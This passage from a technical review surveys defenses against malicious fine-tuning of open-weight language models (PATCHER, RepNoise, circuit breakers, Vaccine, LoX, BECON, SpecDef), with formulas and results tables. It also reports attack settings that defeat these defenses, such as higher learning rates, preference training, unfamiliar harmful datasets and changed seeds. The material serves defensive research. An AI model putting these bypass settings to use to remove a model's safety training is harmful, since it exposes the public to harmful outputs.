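For a small step with learning rate η, the expression in brackets is approximately η‖∇L_harm‖², so the penalty favors weights at which the harmful gradient is small, whether or not the harmful loss is high. The small gradient is meant to slow an attacker who starts from those weights. But the penalty depends only on the loss near the released weights, and the gradient may become large again a few steps away.

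Huang and colleagues designed Booster for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service and so keep control of the training. They report that it makes fine-tuned models less harmful and preserves their performance on the customer's task.

The simulated attackers in TAR and Booster follow a fixed procedure. In AntiDote (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025), training alternates between the model and a network that generates hostile LoRA patches, so the attacks can change as the model changes. But a LoRA patch can alter the weights only in a restricted way. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) counts AntiDote and Booster among the defenses designed mainly for such restricted changes, and warns that their resistance to full-parameter fine-tuning has not been thoroughly tested.

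### PATCHER

If longer simulated attacks make a model more resistant, the obstacle is the cost of running a new one before every update. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* introduces PATCHER, which runs a long attack once and uses the result many times. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for T steps and records the total displacement of the weights:

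δ = θ_attacked − θ

The defender then discards the copy and updates the original model k times with the loss

α L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_safe(θ)

L_safe measures how poorly the model predicts safe answers to harmful requests. One term measures this after the attack, and the other measures it at release. In the main experiments α was 0.5, because setting it to 1 could leave the model incoherent. The displacement δ stays fixed during the k updates while θ changes, so δ gradually becomes outdated. After the k updates, the defender runs a new attack.

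Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and the defender reuses it for 100 updates. Each update then requires three gradient computations on average, one for the attack and two for the two loss terms. Running a new attack before each update would require at least 101, with 100 for the attack and at least one for the update itself. PATCHER's main experiments used 300 attack steps and 1,000 updates per attack, which works out to 2.3 gradient computations per update. The measured times closely match this estimate, since PATCHER took 2.25 hours and plain safety training with the same number of updates took one hour. A version that runs attack and defense at the same time on separate GPUs took 1.55 hours.

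PATCHER's inventors also offer a mathematical reason to simulate long attacks. Let σ be the relative error in the gradient that the defender uses, compared with the exact gradient for a real attack of T_test steps. If T is no larger than T_test, then for small learning rates

σ ≤ η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T)] + terms of order η²

M₋ and M₊ bound the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G bounds the ratio between their gradients. The part containing T_test − T disappears when the simulated attack is as long as the real one. The part containing M₋T_test remains because it comes from the first-order shortcut. A companion result shows that using a displacement for k updates adds an error of about η²M₋M₊Tk, which is small if η is small enough.

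The argument depends on the real attacker using the same data and learning rate as the simulated one, and it covers only plain gradient descent, while the experiments used a more elaborate optimizer. It explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee any level of protection. The experiments partly support it. Resistance was weak with 50 simulated steps, improved quickly up to 300, and improved little after that. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 8.8% when each simulated attack's displacement was used for 200 updates to 11.0% for 500 and 18.2% for 1,000.

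For the main comparison, the inventors took Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, and taught it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. They then applied each defense. The attacker fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples from one of three datasets, mixed with 800 school math problems. A language model, Qwen3-Max, graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success for the attacker. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench. Vaccine is a defense that trains the model to withstand disturbances to its activations.

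| Defense | After BeaverTails attack | After PKU-SafeRLHF attack | After Toxic-DPO attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER had the lowest rate in every column, but its advantage shrank as the data became less familiar. Its simulated attacks also used BeaverTails, though with different examples. Against Toxic-DPO, it beat plain safety training by less than five points. Its advantage after that attack was larger on two other sets of requests, where its rates were 15.7% and 57.3%, compared with 25.2% and 71.1% for plain safety training. Rates were also higher for larger models. After the BeaverTails attack, PATCHER's AdvBench rate was 33.1% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 56.4% for Llama-3-8B, although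 plain safety training left the Llama model at 90.7%.

TAR did worse than plain safety training, but this may reflect the set-up more than the method. Results for a competitor's method are weak evidence until someone has tuned it with equal care. PATCHER's inventors gave the tamper-resistance loss a weight of 4.0, which Tamirisa and colleagues had used for biology knowledge; for refusal, they had used 0.1. PATCHER's inventors also started with a model that had no refusal training, whereas TAR was meant to strengthen refusals that a model already has. On Llama-3-8B they ran out of memory, so they tested the TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. It reached 80.8% on AdvBench, ten points better than plain safety training. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported similar trouble with the methods they adapted, including SOPHON, an image-model defense that never yielded a usable language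 model.

PATCHER's developers then attacked it with settings it had not trained against. In the standard BeaverTails test, the attack success rate was about 21%, averaged over the three sets of requests. Doubling the attacker's learning rate raised it to 44.7%, and multiplying the learning rate by five raised it to 64.4%. Plain safety training did worse in both cases, at 57.3% and 79.9%. PATCHER lost almost all of its advantage when the attacker began with preference training instead of ordinary fine-tuning. Its attack success rates were then 42.1% and 44.6%, compared with 40.7% and 46.8% for plain safety training. The developers suggest simulating several learning rates, optimizers and losses, which is how TAR's developers responded to the attacks that broke their early versions.

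The size of PATCHER's lead also depends on the grader. With Qwen3-Max, the average rate after the BeaverTails attack was about 51% for plain safety training and 21% for PATCHER. With four other language models as graders, the rates were 13.5% to 21.6% for plain safety training and 10.2% to 16.9% for PATCHER, which reduced the lead from 30 points to between three and six. A student also labeled 650 answers by hand and agreed with 74% to 81% of Qwen3-Max's "harmful" labels. PATCHER came first with all five graders, so its rank is better supported than the large reduction in the headline result.

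## Defenders' own experiments: disrupting the representations of harmful content

Instead of simulating attacks, other defenders try to change what the model computes when it processes harmful text.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for the token, called the token's hidden representation at that layer. These numbers are the activations described earlier. Llama-2-7b has 32 layers, and each produces a list of 4,096 numbers per token. The model uses the last layer's list to compute the probability of each possible next token.

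Several studies suggest that ordinary safety training leaves the representations of harmful content in place and merely routes around them, which would explain why a few examples can undo it. Defenses that follow the information-removal template therefore try to strip the useful information from these activations. For a layer that computes s = Wz from its input activations z, the gradient of the harmful loss is

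∇L_harm with respect to W = g zᵀ

where g is the gradient with respect to s. If z varied randomly instead of reflecting the content of the text, the updates from different examples would have little in common and would largely cancel out.

The same idea has an information-theoretic form. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the activations Z reveal about the text X. Because the model computes its output Y only from Z,

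I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

so activations that revealed nothing about a text would leave the output unrelated to it. But the inequality describes a model with fixed weights. An attacker changes the weights, and the text still enters the first layer intact, so further training could in principle rebuild what the defender removed.

### Representation Noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed their defense, RepNoise, for an attacker who has the weights and controls all later training. The defender needs pairs of examples, in which the same harmful question has a harmful answer and a safe one, usually a refusal. Training minimizes

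L_retain(θ) − a log L_harm(θ) + b L_noise(θ)

where a and b are constants.

The retain loss, L_retain, is the usual prediction loss on the safe answers. It keeps the model fluent and preserves its refusals while the other two terms change its weights.

The second term raises the loss on harmful answers, a technique called gradient ascent. Rosati and colleagues apply it at every layer by feeding that layer's activations directly into the model's output stage and measuring how well they predict the harmful answer. They then take the logarithm of the average loss, L. The gradient of log L is ∇L/L, so the term's effect weakens as the loss grows and does not overwhelm the other terms.

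The noise loss, L_noise, pushes the model's activations on harmful answers toward random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Neither this term nor the ascent term applies to the question, because the model must still process a harmful question correctly to refuse it.

To measure how far the activations are from noise, Rosati and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two collections of points using only samples from each. A function k gives each pair of points a similarity, which is 1 if they coincide and near 0 if they are far apart. Then

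MMD² = average k within the activations + average k within the noise − 2 × average k between them

If the two collections have the same distribution, points are as similar across collections as within them, and MMD² is zero. If every activation lay at 3 on a line and every noise sample at 0, MMD² with k = exp(−distance²/2) would be 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.011, or about 1.98. The defender computes MMD² at each layer and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

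However, MMD compares the activations as a group, so it can fall to zero while each text still produces its own recognizable activations, as long as the activations are spread like noise overall. A low MMD therefore does not prove that the information is gone. With the settings used for the main results, a simple classifier could still recognize harmful text from the activations almost as well as before. The theoretical argument for RepNoise also has gaps, because Rosati and colleagues derive it from a simplified model of training that leaves out randomness and a term related to curvature.

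### RepNoise's results

Rosati and colleagues used RepNoise to defend Llama-2-7b-chat, with 10,000 pairs based on BeaverTails. This took about two hours on four GPUs, which they estimate would cost less than three Canadian dollars to rent. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at several learning rates and had a classifier score its answers to new harmful questions on a scale from 0 to 1. The defended and undefended models both scored 0.05 before the attacks.

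| Defense | 1,000 examples, rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, rate 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, rate 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Retain and ascent terms only | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

These attacks used the same examples as the defense, which is the best case for a defender. RepNoise also resisted attacks that used unseen examples from BeaverTails. Rosati and colleagues excluded five categories of harm, including violence and crime, from the defense data. When they attacked with those categories, no score exceeded 0.14.

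The defense reduced general ability only slightly, with the MMLU score falling from 0.46 to 0.45. On five harmless tasks of converting text into structured data, the defended model learned as well as the original. But it fully answered only 71% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 88% for the original model.

Removing one term at a time showed that RepNoise needs both its ascent term and its noise term. After the attack with 10,000 examples at the higher rate, the score was 0.71 without the noise term and 0.74 without the ascent term. In the mildest attack, the version without the ascent term scored 0.77 and was more vulnerable than the undefended model.

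### Depth across layers

Rosati and colleagues attribute RepNoise's resistance to its depth, meaning that it alters representations throughout the model. Training with only the retain and ascent terms changed the weights most in the last layers and made harmful answers unlikely only near the output. RepNoise spread both changes more evenly across the layers.

They tested this explanation by freezing some layers during the defense, so RepNoise could change only the others. The table shows harmfulness after two attacks.

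| Layers frozen during the defense | 10,000 examples, rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, rate 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20–31 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The defense failed completely when the earliest layers were frozen, so changing them appears necessary. The results for the last layers are less consistent. Freezing only the final layer raised the score after the larger attack to 0.67, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the final layer, had almost no effect. Some of the variation may therefore come from unstable training rather than the depth of the frozen layers.

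### The limits Rosati and colleagues admitted

RepNoise protected the model only against data similar to the defense data. Rosati and colleagues attacked the defended model with 100 questions from HEx-PHI, another collection of harmful requests, and harmfulness reached 0.74. This attack took only about 50 steps, with 64 examples per step and 25 passes through the data. The same attack with 100 examples from BeaverTails, the dataset used for the defense, reached only 0.06. Adding the other 230 HEx-PHI questions to the defense data lowered harmfulness under the HEx-PHI attack to 0.01, but a defender cannot collect every kind of data that an attacker might use. In the mildest attack that trained the model on toxic text, a model defended with BeaverTails had a toxicity score of 0.63, higher than the undefended model's 0.40.

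Stronger training on familiar data also defeated the defense. With 10,000 examples, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ raised harmfulness to 0.74, and a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ was enough with a second pass through the data. Rates above 8 × 10⁻⁴ ruined the model's text, but the attacker could still use the rates in between.

The defense was hard to reproduce. Doubling the defense's learning rate raised the score after the strongest attack in the main comparison from 0.12 to 0.74. Changing the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training, from 42 to 7 raised it to 0.75. For a third seed, the paper's table shows a failure, but its text describes a success. A defender can try many seeds and release the best-performing model, but that choice will favor resistance to the attacks the defender tested. Qi, Wei and colleagues later overturned RepNoise's main claims by varying details such as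 the seed and the fine-tuning data.

Some of the lowest scores in the table also come from models that attacks left incoherent rather than capable and safe. RepNoise kept harmfulness at or below 0.12 on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and four Qwen models, but Rosati and colleagues note that very low scores often meant the model's output had collapsed. One attacked Qwen model answered a question about stealing corn with ungrammatical repetition. With RepNoise, Llama-2-7b-chat also lost its fluency at two of the learning rates they tried, whereas the undefended model stayed fluent and became harmful at those rates.

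### Circuit breakers and contrastive training

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues also changed harmful representations, but mainly to stop jailbreak prompts. Refusal training teaches a model to respond safely to particular inputs, and attackers keep finding inputs it didn't cover. Zou and colleagues reasoned that every successful jailbreak must put the model into the internal states that produce harmful text, so a defender could disrupt those states without anticipating each prompt.

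Their method, representation rerouting, keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and trains a LoRA patch with two losses. On harmful text, with r₀ the original activations and r the new ones, the loss is

L_reroute = max(0, cos(r, r₀))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training lowers the cosine to 0 but no further, so the new activations no longer resemble those that produced the harmful text. The retain loss is the distance ‖r − r₀‖ on ordinary text. Training begins with only the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the retain loss until the two count equally.

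A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the states that the defender wants to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore trained on the harmful answers alone, without the requests. They added refusals to the retain data so that the model would keep refusing normally.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests, nine of which used an attack. When the attacker supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, compliance fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. Zou and colleagues reported 9.6% compliance under attacks that directly alter the numerical form of the input, which requires access to the weights. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported 100% after a few simple changes to the attack.

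None of these attacks retrains the model, and neither loss accounts for the effects of retraining. The defense is a LoRA patch, so a short fine-tuning run might counteract it. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested relearning in 2026, a circuit-breaker model regained biology knowledge within an average of 23 to 300 steps, depending on the learning rate.

Hossain and colleagues describe a newer defense, CRL, as an extension of circuit breakers that uses contrastive representation learning. Contrastive training draws some representations together and pushes others apart. One common contrastive loss is

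max(0, d(z, z₊) − d(z, z₋) + m)

where d is a distance, z₊ is an example that should lie close to z, z₋ is one that should lie far away, and m is the required gap. For safety, a defender can use such a loss to separate harmful from harmless representations. Rerouting only moves harmful activations away from their old positions, whereas a contrastive loss also controls where they lie relative to other activations. That extra structure did not make CRL tamper-resistant in Hossain and colleagues' tests, where at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score of each model, including the CRL and circuit-breaker versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, above 0.74.

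### Vaccine and T-Vaccine

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, took the opposite approach to RepNoise by training refusals to survive changes in the activations and leaving harmful representations alone. Vaccine, like Booster, is meant for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, whose customers may mix a few harmful examples into ordinary data.

They had noticed that activations on safety data moved further from their original values when the customer's data contained more harmful examples. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW, its output on an input x becomes

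(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ε, where ε = ΔWx

Huang and colleagues call the shift ε "harmful embedding drift" and suspect that it causes refusals to fail. In their experiments, drift and refusal failures increased together, which is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

Vaccine prepares the model by adding an artificial shift during safety training. At each step, the defender computes the gradient gₗ of the safety loss with respect to the activations of every layer l and shifts them in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

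εₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖

L is the number of layers, and ρ sets the total size of the shift. The defender then updates the weights so that the model still refuses with the shift in place. Each step requires two passes through the model, which roughly doubles the training time.

When 5% of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful, Llama-2-7b gave unsafe answers to 42.8% of harmful prompts after Vaccine and 52.6% after plain safety training. When 20% were harmful, the gap was smaller, at 56.6% and 60.0%. Huang and colleagues argue that a company would probably notice such a large share of harmful data, but nobody screens the data used to attack an open-weight model. In the RepNoise comparison above, where all the data was harmful, Vaccine helped only in the mildest attack.

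In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that shifting only about the first 20 of Llama-2-7b's 32 layers worked better than shifting all of them. After fine-tuning, 14.6% of answers were unsafe, compared with 23.8% when they shifted all 32. Like the RepNoise freezing experiment, this result suggests that the last layers matter less for a defense, although both experiments used models from the same family.

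Their method, T-Vaccine, selects layers at random, and a layer where harmful examples produce twice the gradient is twice as likely to be selected. At each step the defender shifts and trains eight layers and freezes the rest. This cuts peak memory from 34.3 to 23.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer GPU. The table shows how the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples varies with the share of those examples that were harmful.

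| Defense | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 40% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 14.4 | 30.9 | 71.9 | 79.2 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 26.6 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| TAR | 11.4 | 19.2 | 35.7 | 53.7 |
| Vaccine | 9.2 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 59.9 |
| T-Vaccine | 4.4 | 15.0 | 30.3 | 48.3 |

T-Vaccine had the lowest rate of unsafe answers at every share of harmful training examples, but Liu and colleagues ran the competing defenses themselves, and all the attacks used LoRA, a restricted form of training. Even with LoRA, the model protected by T-Vaccine gave unsafe answers almost half the time when 400 of the 1,000 training examples were harmful, and an attacker who holds the weights can train on harmful examples alone.

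## Defenders' own experiments: reshaping the loss surface to slow harmful training

Other defenders try to limit how much an attacker gains from each gradient step. They picture the loss as a surface, where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. Harmful fine-tuning moves the weights downhill, and the shape of the surface near the released weights affects how fast they descend. Defenders disagree about whether a flat or steep surface is better.

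### Curvature and the size of a step

Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. For one weight, it is the second derivative of the loss. For n weights, the Hessian, an n by n matrix written H, holds the second derivatives for every pair of weights. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and those of the Hessian measure curvature in different directions. The condition number compares the largest with the smallest:

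κ = σ_max / σ_min

Two weights are enough to show why the ratio matters. Suppose the loss is

L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²)

so the curvature is 100 along x and 1 along y, and κ is 100. One gradient step with learning rate η gives

x(new) = (1 − 100η)x and y(new) = (1 − η)y

If the learning rate η is above 0.02, x overshoots zero by more at every step and training diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate for both weights. At a rate of 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 230 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. If the curvature along x were 10,000, the rate that brings x to zero in one step would be 0.0001, and y would take about 23,000 steps.

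Practical optimizers need fewer steps than this. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, makes the number of steps grow roughly with √κ instead of κ, which would reduce 23,000 steps to a few hundred.

A high condition number does not slow every attack. In the first example, the loss at x = 1 and y = 1 is 50.5. One step at a learning rate of 0.01 reduces it to 0.49, because nearly all of the original loss came from the steep direction. An attacker who only needed a loss below 1 would be finished after that step. Poor conditioning delays harmful fine-tuning only if the attacker has to make progress along the flat directions.

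### Flattening the ground around a safe model

Flattening methods follow the robust-region template described earlier, which aims to keep a model safe when its weights change a little. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) searches for weights where the loss stays low throughout the surrounding neighborhood. Its inventors designed it to improve models' performance on new data. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies it to unlearning.

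They started from negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that treats the text to be forgotten as a set of rejected answers. With ordinary NPO, one pass over 20 to 60 examples of the removed biology text could make Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, give harmful answers again. The sharpness-aware version minimizes

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ L_retain(θ)

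where L_forget is low when the model has forgotten the text and ρ limits the size of the weight change δ. For small ρ, the most damaging change points along the gradient, and substituting it gives

L_forget(θ) + ρ‖∇L_forget(θ)‖ + λ L_retain(θ)

The new term penalizes the slope. Its gradient is ρHv, where H is the Hessian and v is the direction of steepest increase, so reducing the penalty also tends to reduce the curvature in that direction. Fan and colleagues report that SAM and several other smoothing techniques consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and on MUSE, a test of whether a model has forgotten copyrighted text.

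Models forget some safety examples more easily than others, and an average loss can hide the fragile ones. If 80% of the examples have a loss of 0.1 after a disturbance to the weights and 20% have a loss of 1.5, the average is only 0.38. VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment) disturbs the weights during safety training and, as Zloczower and colleagues describe it, prioritizes the group of examples on which the model is currently doing worse.

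A third method, *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), needs no further training. It starts with two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. Subtracting the first from the second gives ΔW, the change that safety training made to each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple pieces, each sized by its singular value. When the researchers fine-tuned several safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B on math problems, the largest pieces' share of the total change shrank, and the versions in which it shrank most tended to lose the most safety.

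LoX therefore enlarges those pieces before release:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + αP_k(ΔW)

P_k keeps only the k largest pieces. The main experiments used k = 6 and α = 1.25, so the six largest pieces grew to 2.25 times their original size. Perin and colleagues chose six because that was the fewest pieces that could, on their own, bring the attack success rate within one percentage point of the safety-trained model's. The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning.

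| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| Identity shifting (10 examples of an obedient persona) | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Pure Bad (100 harmful examples) | 63% | 9% |

The model learned math almost as well as before, with 36.5% accuracy compared with 37.1%. Perin and colleagues attribute the protection to flatness. They mapped the attack success rate over nearby weights and found that the original model lay in a narrow safe region and that LoX had moved it to a broader one.

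Distance may also explain part of the result. If fine-tuning cancels as much change as the original six pieces contain, the ordinary model has none of it left, while the LoX model still has 1.25 times the original amount. A longer attack could cancel the rest, and the two harmful datasets in this comparison were very small.

### Making the harmful task ill-conditioned

Rosati and colleagues, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, argue that simply flattening the surface is unlikely to slow an attacker, because a flatter surface permits larger steps. In the two-weight example, reducing the curvature along x from 100 to 10 would raise the highest stable learning rate from 0.02 to 0.2. At a rate of 0.1, y would fall to a tenth of its starting value in about 22 steps instead of 230. They acknowledge that a subtler kind of flattening might still give some resistance. Flattening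 is meant to keep the model safe while the weights move, rather than to stop an attacker from moving them far in a useful direction, which is the aim of sharpening.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, turned the sharpening idea into a definition. Their attacker takes a feature extractor θ, the part of a model that converts an input into useful numbers, and leaves it fixed. The attacker then trains only a linear classifier on top of it, a technique called linear probing. For a squared-error loss, the Hessian for the classifier's weights is

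H(θ) = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

and X is the matrix of input data. Let I stand for using the raw inputs with no extractor. An extractor is immunized if

κ(H_harm(θ)) ≫ κ(H_harm(I))

κ(H_main(θ)) ≤ κ(H_main(I))

and the model still performs well on its main task. The first condition makes the harmful task harder to learn by gradient descent, and the second protects the main task.

The data determine whether both conditions can be met. Suppose K has diagonal values 4 and 1 for the main task, and 1 and 4 for the harmful one, so κ is 4 for each. An extractor that halves the first input and leaves the second unchanged gives a Hessian with diagonal values 1 and 1 for the main task, and 0.25 and 4 for the harmful one. κ therefore falls to 1 for the main task and rises to 16 for the harmful one. But if the harmful data also had 4 and 1, in that order, any extractor would affect both tasks equally. The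 method therefore needs harmful data whose main directions of variation differ from those of the useful data.

To find such an extractor, Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to the main-task loss. In terms of singular values, they are

R_ill = 2 / (mean of σ² − σ_min²), for the harmful task

R_well = ½(σ_max² − mean of σ²), for the main task

Lowering R_ill spreads the singular values of the harmful Hessian apart, and lowering R_well draws those of the main-task Hessian together. A sufficiently small, suitably scaled step on either penalty alone provably changes the condition number κ in the intended direction, provided no other singular value ties with the extreme one. The guarantees do not cover actual training, which combines both penalties with the main-task loss.

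The method worked well on linear models. On house-price data, it multiplied the harmful task's condition number by 18.9 and reduced the main task's to about a twentieth of its original value. Using R_ill alone multiplied the harmful task's condition number by 90 and the main task's by 72, which made both tasks hard to learn. On handwritten digits, the full method succeeded for all 90 pairings of a main digit with a "harmful" one.

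They then tried two deep image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The stand-ins for harmful tasks were recognizing car models and guessing the country where a photograph was taken.

| Model and harmful task | Harmful κ, relative to start | ImageNet κ, relative to start | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
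| ViT, cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

The condition numbers changed as intended, and linear probing on the car images improved more slowly than with the other methods. But these deep-network tests still rely on the most important assumption, that the attacker trains only the final classifier. Someone with the weights can train the whole network, and its Hessian then changes with every step. Even in the linear setting, the theory concerns gradient descent, but a least-squares problem can also be solved exactly without gradient steps.

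The increases are also small compared with what attackers can afford. If the number of steps grew in proportion to κ, the largest increase in the table would raise the cost of the 1,000-step attack in the earlier example from 40 cents to about $8.

### Plateaus in language models

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* extends this approach to language models and disputes part of its reasoning. The standard formula says that after t steps at a suitable constant rate,

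‖θₜ − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²

where θ* is the attacker's best result. This is an upper limit on the remaining distance. A large κ makes the limit shrink slowly, but the attacker may still get there much sooner. The paper derives a lower limit on the remaining harmful loss as well, and this depends on the size of the gradients along the way. To keep the loss high, a defender needs a large condition number and small harmful gradients, which means releasing the model on a plateau.

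For the idealized bowl-shaped losses in the theory, the two goals are connected:

½‖∇L_harm(θ)‖² ≥ σ_min (L_harm(θ) − L*)

where L* is the lowest possible harmful loss. If the loss is 2 above that minimum and the gradient has length 0.1, σ_min can be at most 0.0025. A plateau far above the minimum therefore requires at least one very flat direction.

The resulting defense, BECON, penalizes the drop in harmful loss after one small step of harmful training, as Booster does. BECON's step has a fixed length ρ, so the drop is roughly ρ‖∇L_harm‖. Penalizing it therefore penalizes the slope of the harmful loss, just as SAM penalizes the slope of the forgetting loss. BECON thus combines flattening and sharpening.

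Its second part estimates the condition number without building the Hessian, which for a 7-billion-parameter model would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The defender splits a batch of harmful examples into groups and computes each group's gradient. In an approximate Hessian, the longest gradient gives a lower limit on the largest singular value, and the shortest gives an upper limit on the smallest nonzero one. Training makes the longest gradient longer and the shortest one shorter. Lengthening any harmful gradient works against the plateau term, so the defender has to balance the two terms.

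An experiment with Llama-2-7B suggests that the plateau term protects the model more than the condition-number terms do. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest math problems, a model with only standard safety training gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. The condition-number terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

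BECON was much less resistant to purely harmful data. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, its rate of harmful answers was 1.0% after five passes through the data, 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. RepNoise did worse after five passes, at 13.0%, but better after 20, at 15.7%. Increasing the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ raised BECON's rate after five passes to 34.3%. The comparison included TAR and RepNoise but no undefended model, so it does not show how much BECON delayed the harmful training.

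The defense worked better against relearning with a small budget. Zephyr-7B-beta scored 26% on the biology part of WMDP after NPO unlearning and 63% after relearning from 60 examples. With BECON added, the score after relearning was 36%. The defense somewhat reduced general ability in the main Llama tests, where accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%.

### How SpecDef raises curvature

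Rosati and colleagues tried to slow attackers by sharpening the loss surface, which means increasing its curvature, without trying to single out harmful data. They chose this over two other approaches. A defender could trap training in a poor local minimum, but such minima are rare in deep networks, hard to find, and possible to escape with noisy training. A defender could also move the weights far from the attacker's goal, but pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks.

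Let c be an upper limit on the curvature that training encounters. For gradient descent on any smooth loss, a number of steps that guarantees a slope no larger than ε is

t = (c‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε²

For Nesterov's accelerated method on a bowl-shaped loss, a number that guarantees a loss within ε of the minimum is

t = √(2c‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

Multiplying c by 100 raises the first number 10,000-fold and the second about tenfold. Both are worst-case guarantees, so a real attack may need fewer steps. High curvature hinders an attack more directly by making ordinary learning rates unstable.

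To control curvature without computing the Hessian, Rosati and colleagues show that part of it is a product AWC, where W is one of the model's weight matrices and A and C depend on the other layers. The largest singular value of the whole Hessian then satisfies

σ_max(H) ≥ σ_r(A) σ_max(W) σ_s(C) cos φ₁ cos φ₂

Here σ_r and σ_s are chosen singular values of A and C, and the angles φ₁ and φ₂ measure how well the matrices line up. Enlarging the largest singular value of W therefore raises the curvature, unless poor alignment brings cos φ₁ or cos φ₂ close to zero.

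For example, in a network with one weight per layer and output f = w₃w₂w₁x, the second derivative of f with respect to w₁ and w₃ is w₂x, so the middle weight scales the curvature between its neighbors. Suppose all three weights and x equal 1, and the defender multiplies w₂ by 1,000 and inserts a new layer with weight v = 0.001 after it. The output is still 1, but changing v by 0.001 changes the output by 1. With a squared-error loss, the curvature along v is about one million near a good fit, and plain gradient descent diverges at learning rates above roughly 2 × 10⁻⁶.

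SpecDef (spectral deformation) does the same with matrices. It decomposes a selected weight matrix into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. It then multiplies the k largest singular values by a factor α to give Σ′, and adds a layer, UΣ(Σ′)⁻¹Uᵀ, that cancels the change in the output. Processing ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, took under 15 seconds.

To choose α, the defender finds the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns and starts with its reciprocal. Many language models stop learning at rates below about 10⁻⁶, which suggests an α of one million, although smaller values sometimes sufficed. Common optimizers such as Adam move each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. In the one-weight example with α at one million, a step of 10⁻⁶ in v would change the output by about 1. An attacker's training should therefore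 wreck the model at normal learning rates and accomplish nothing at lower ones.

### SpecDef's tests on language models

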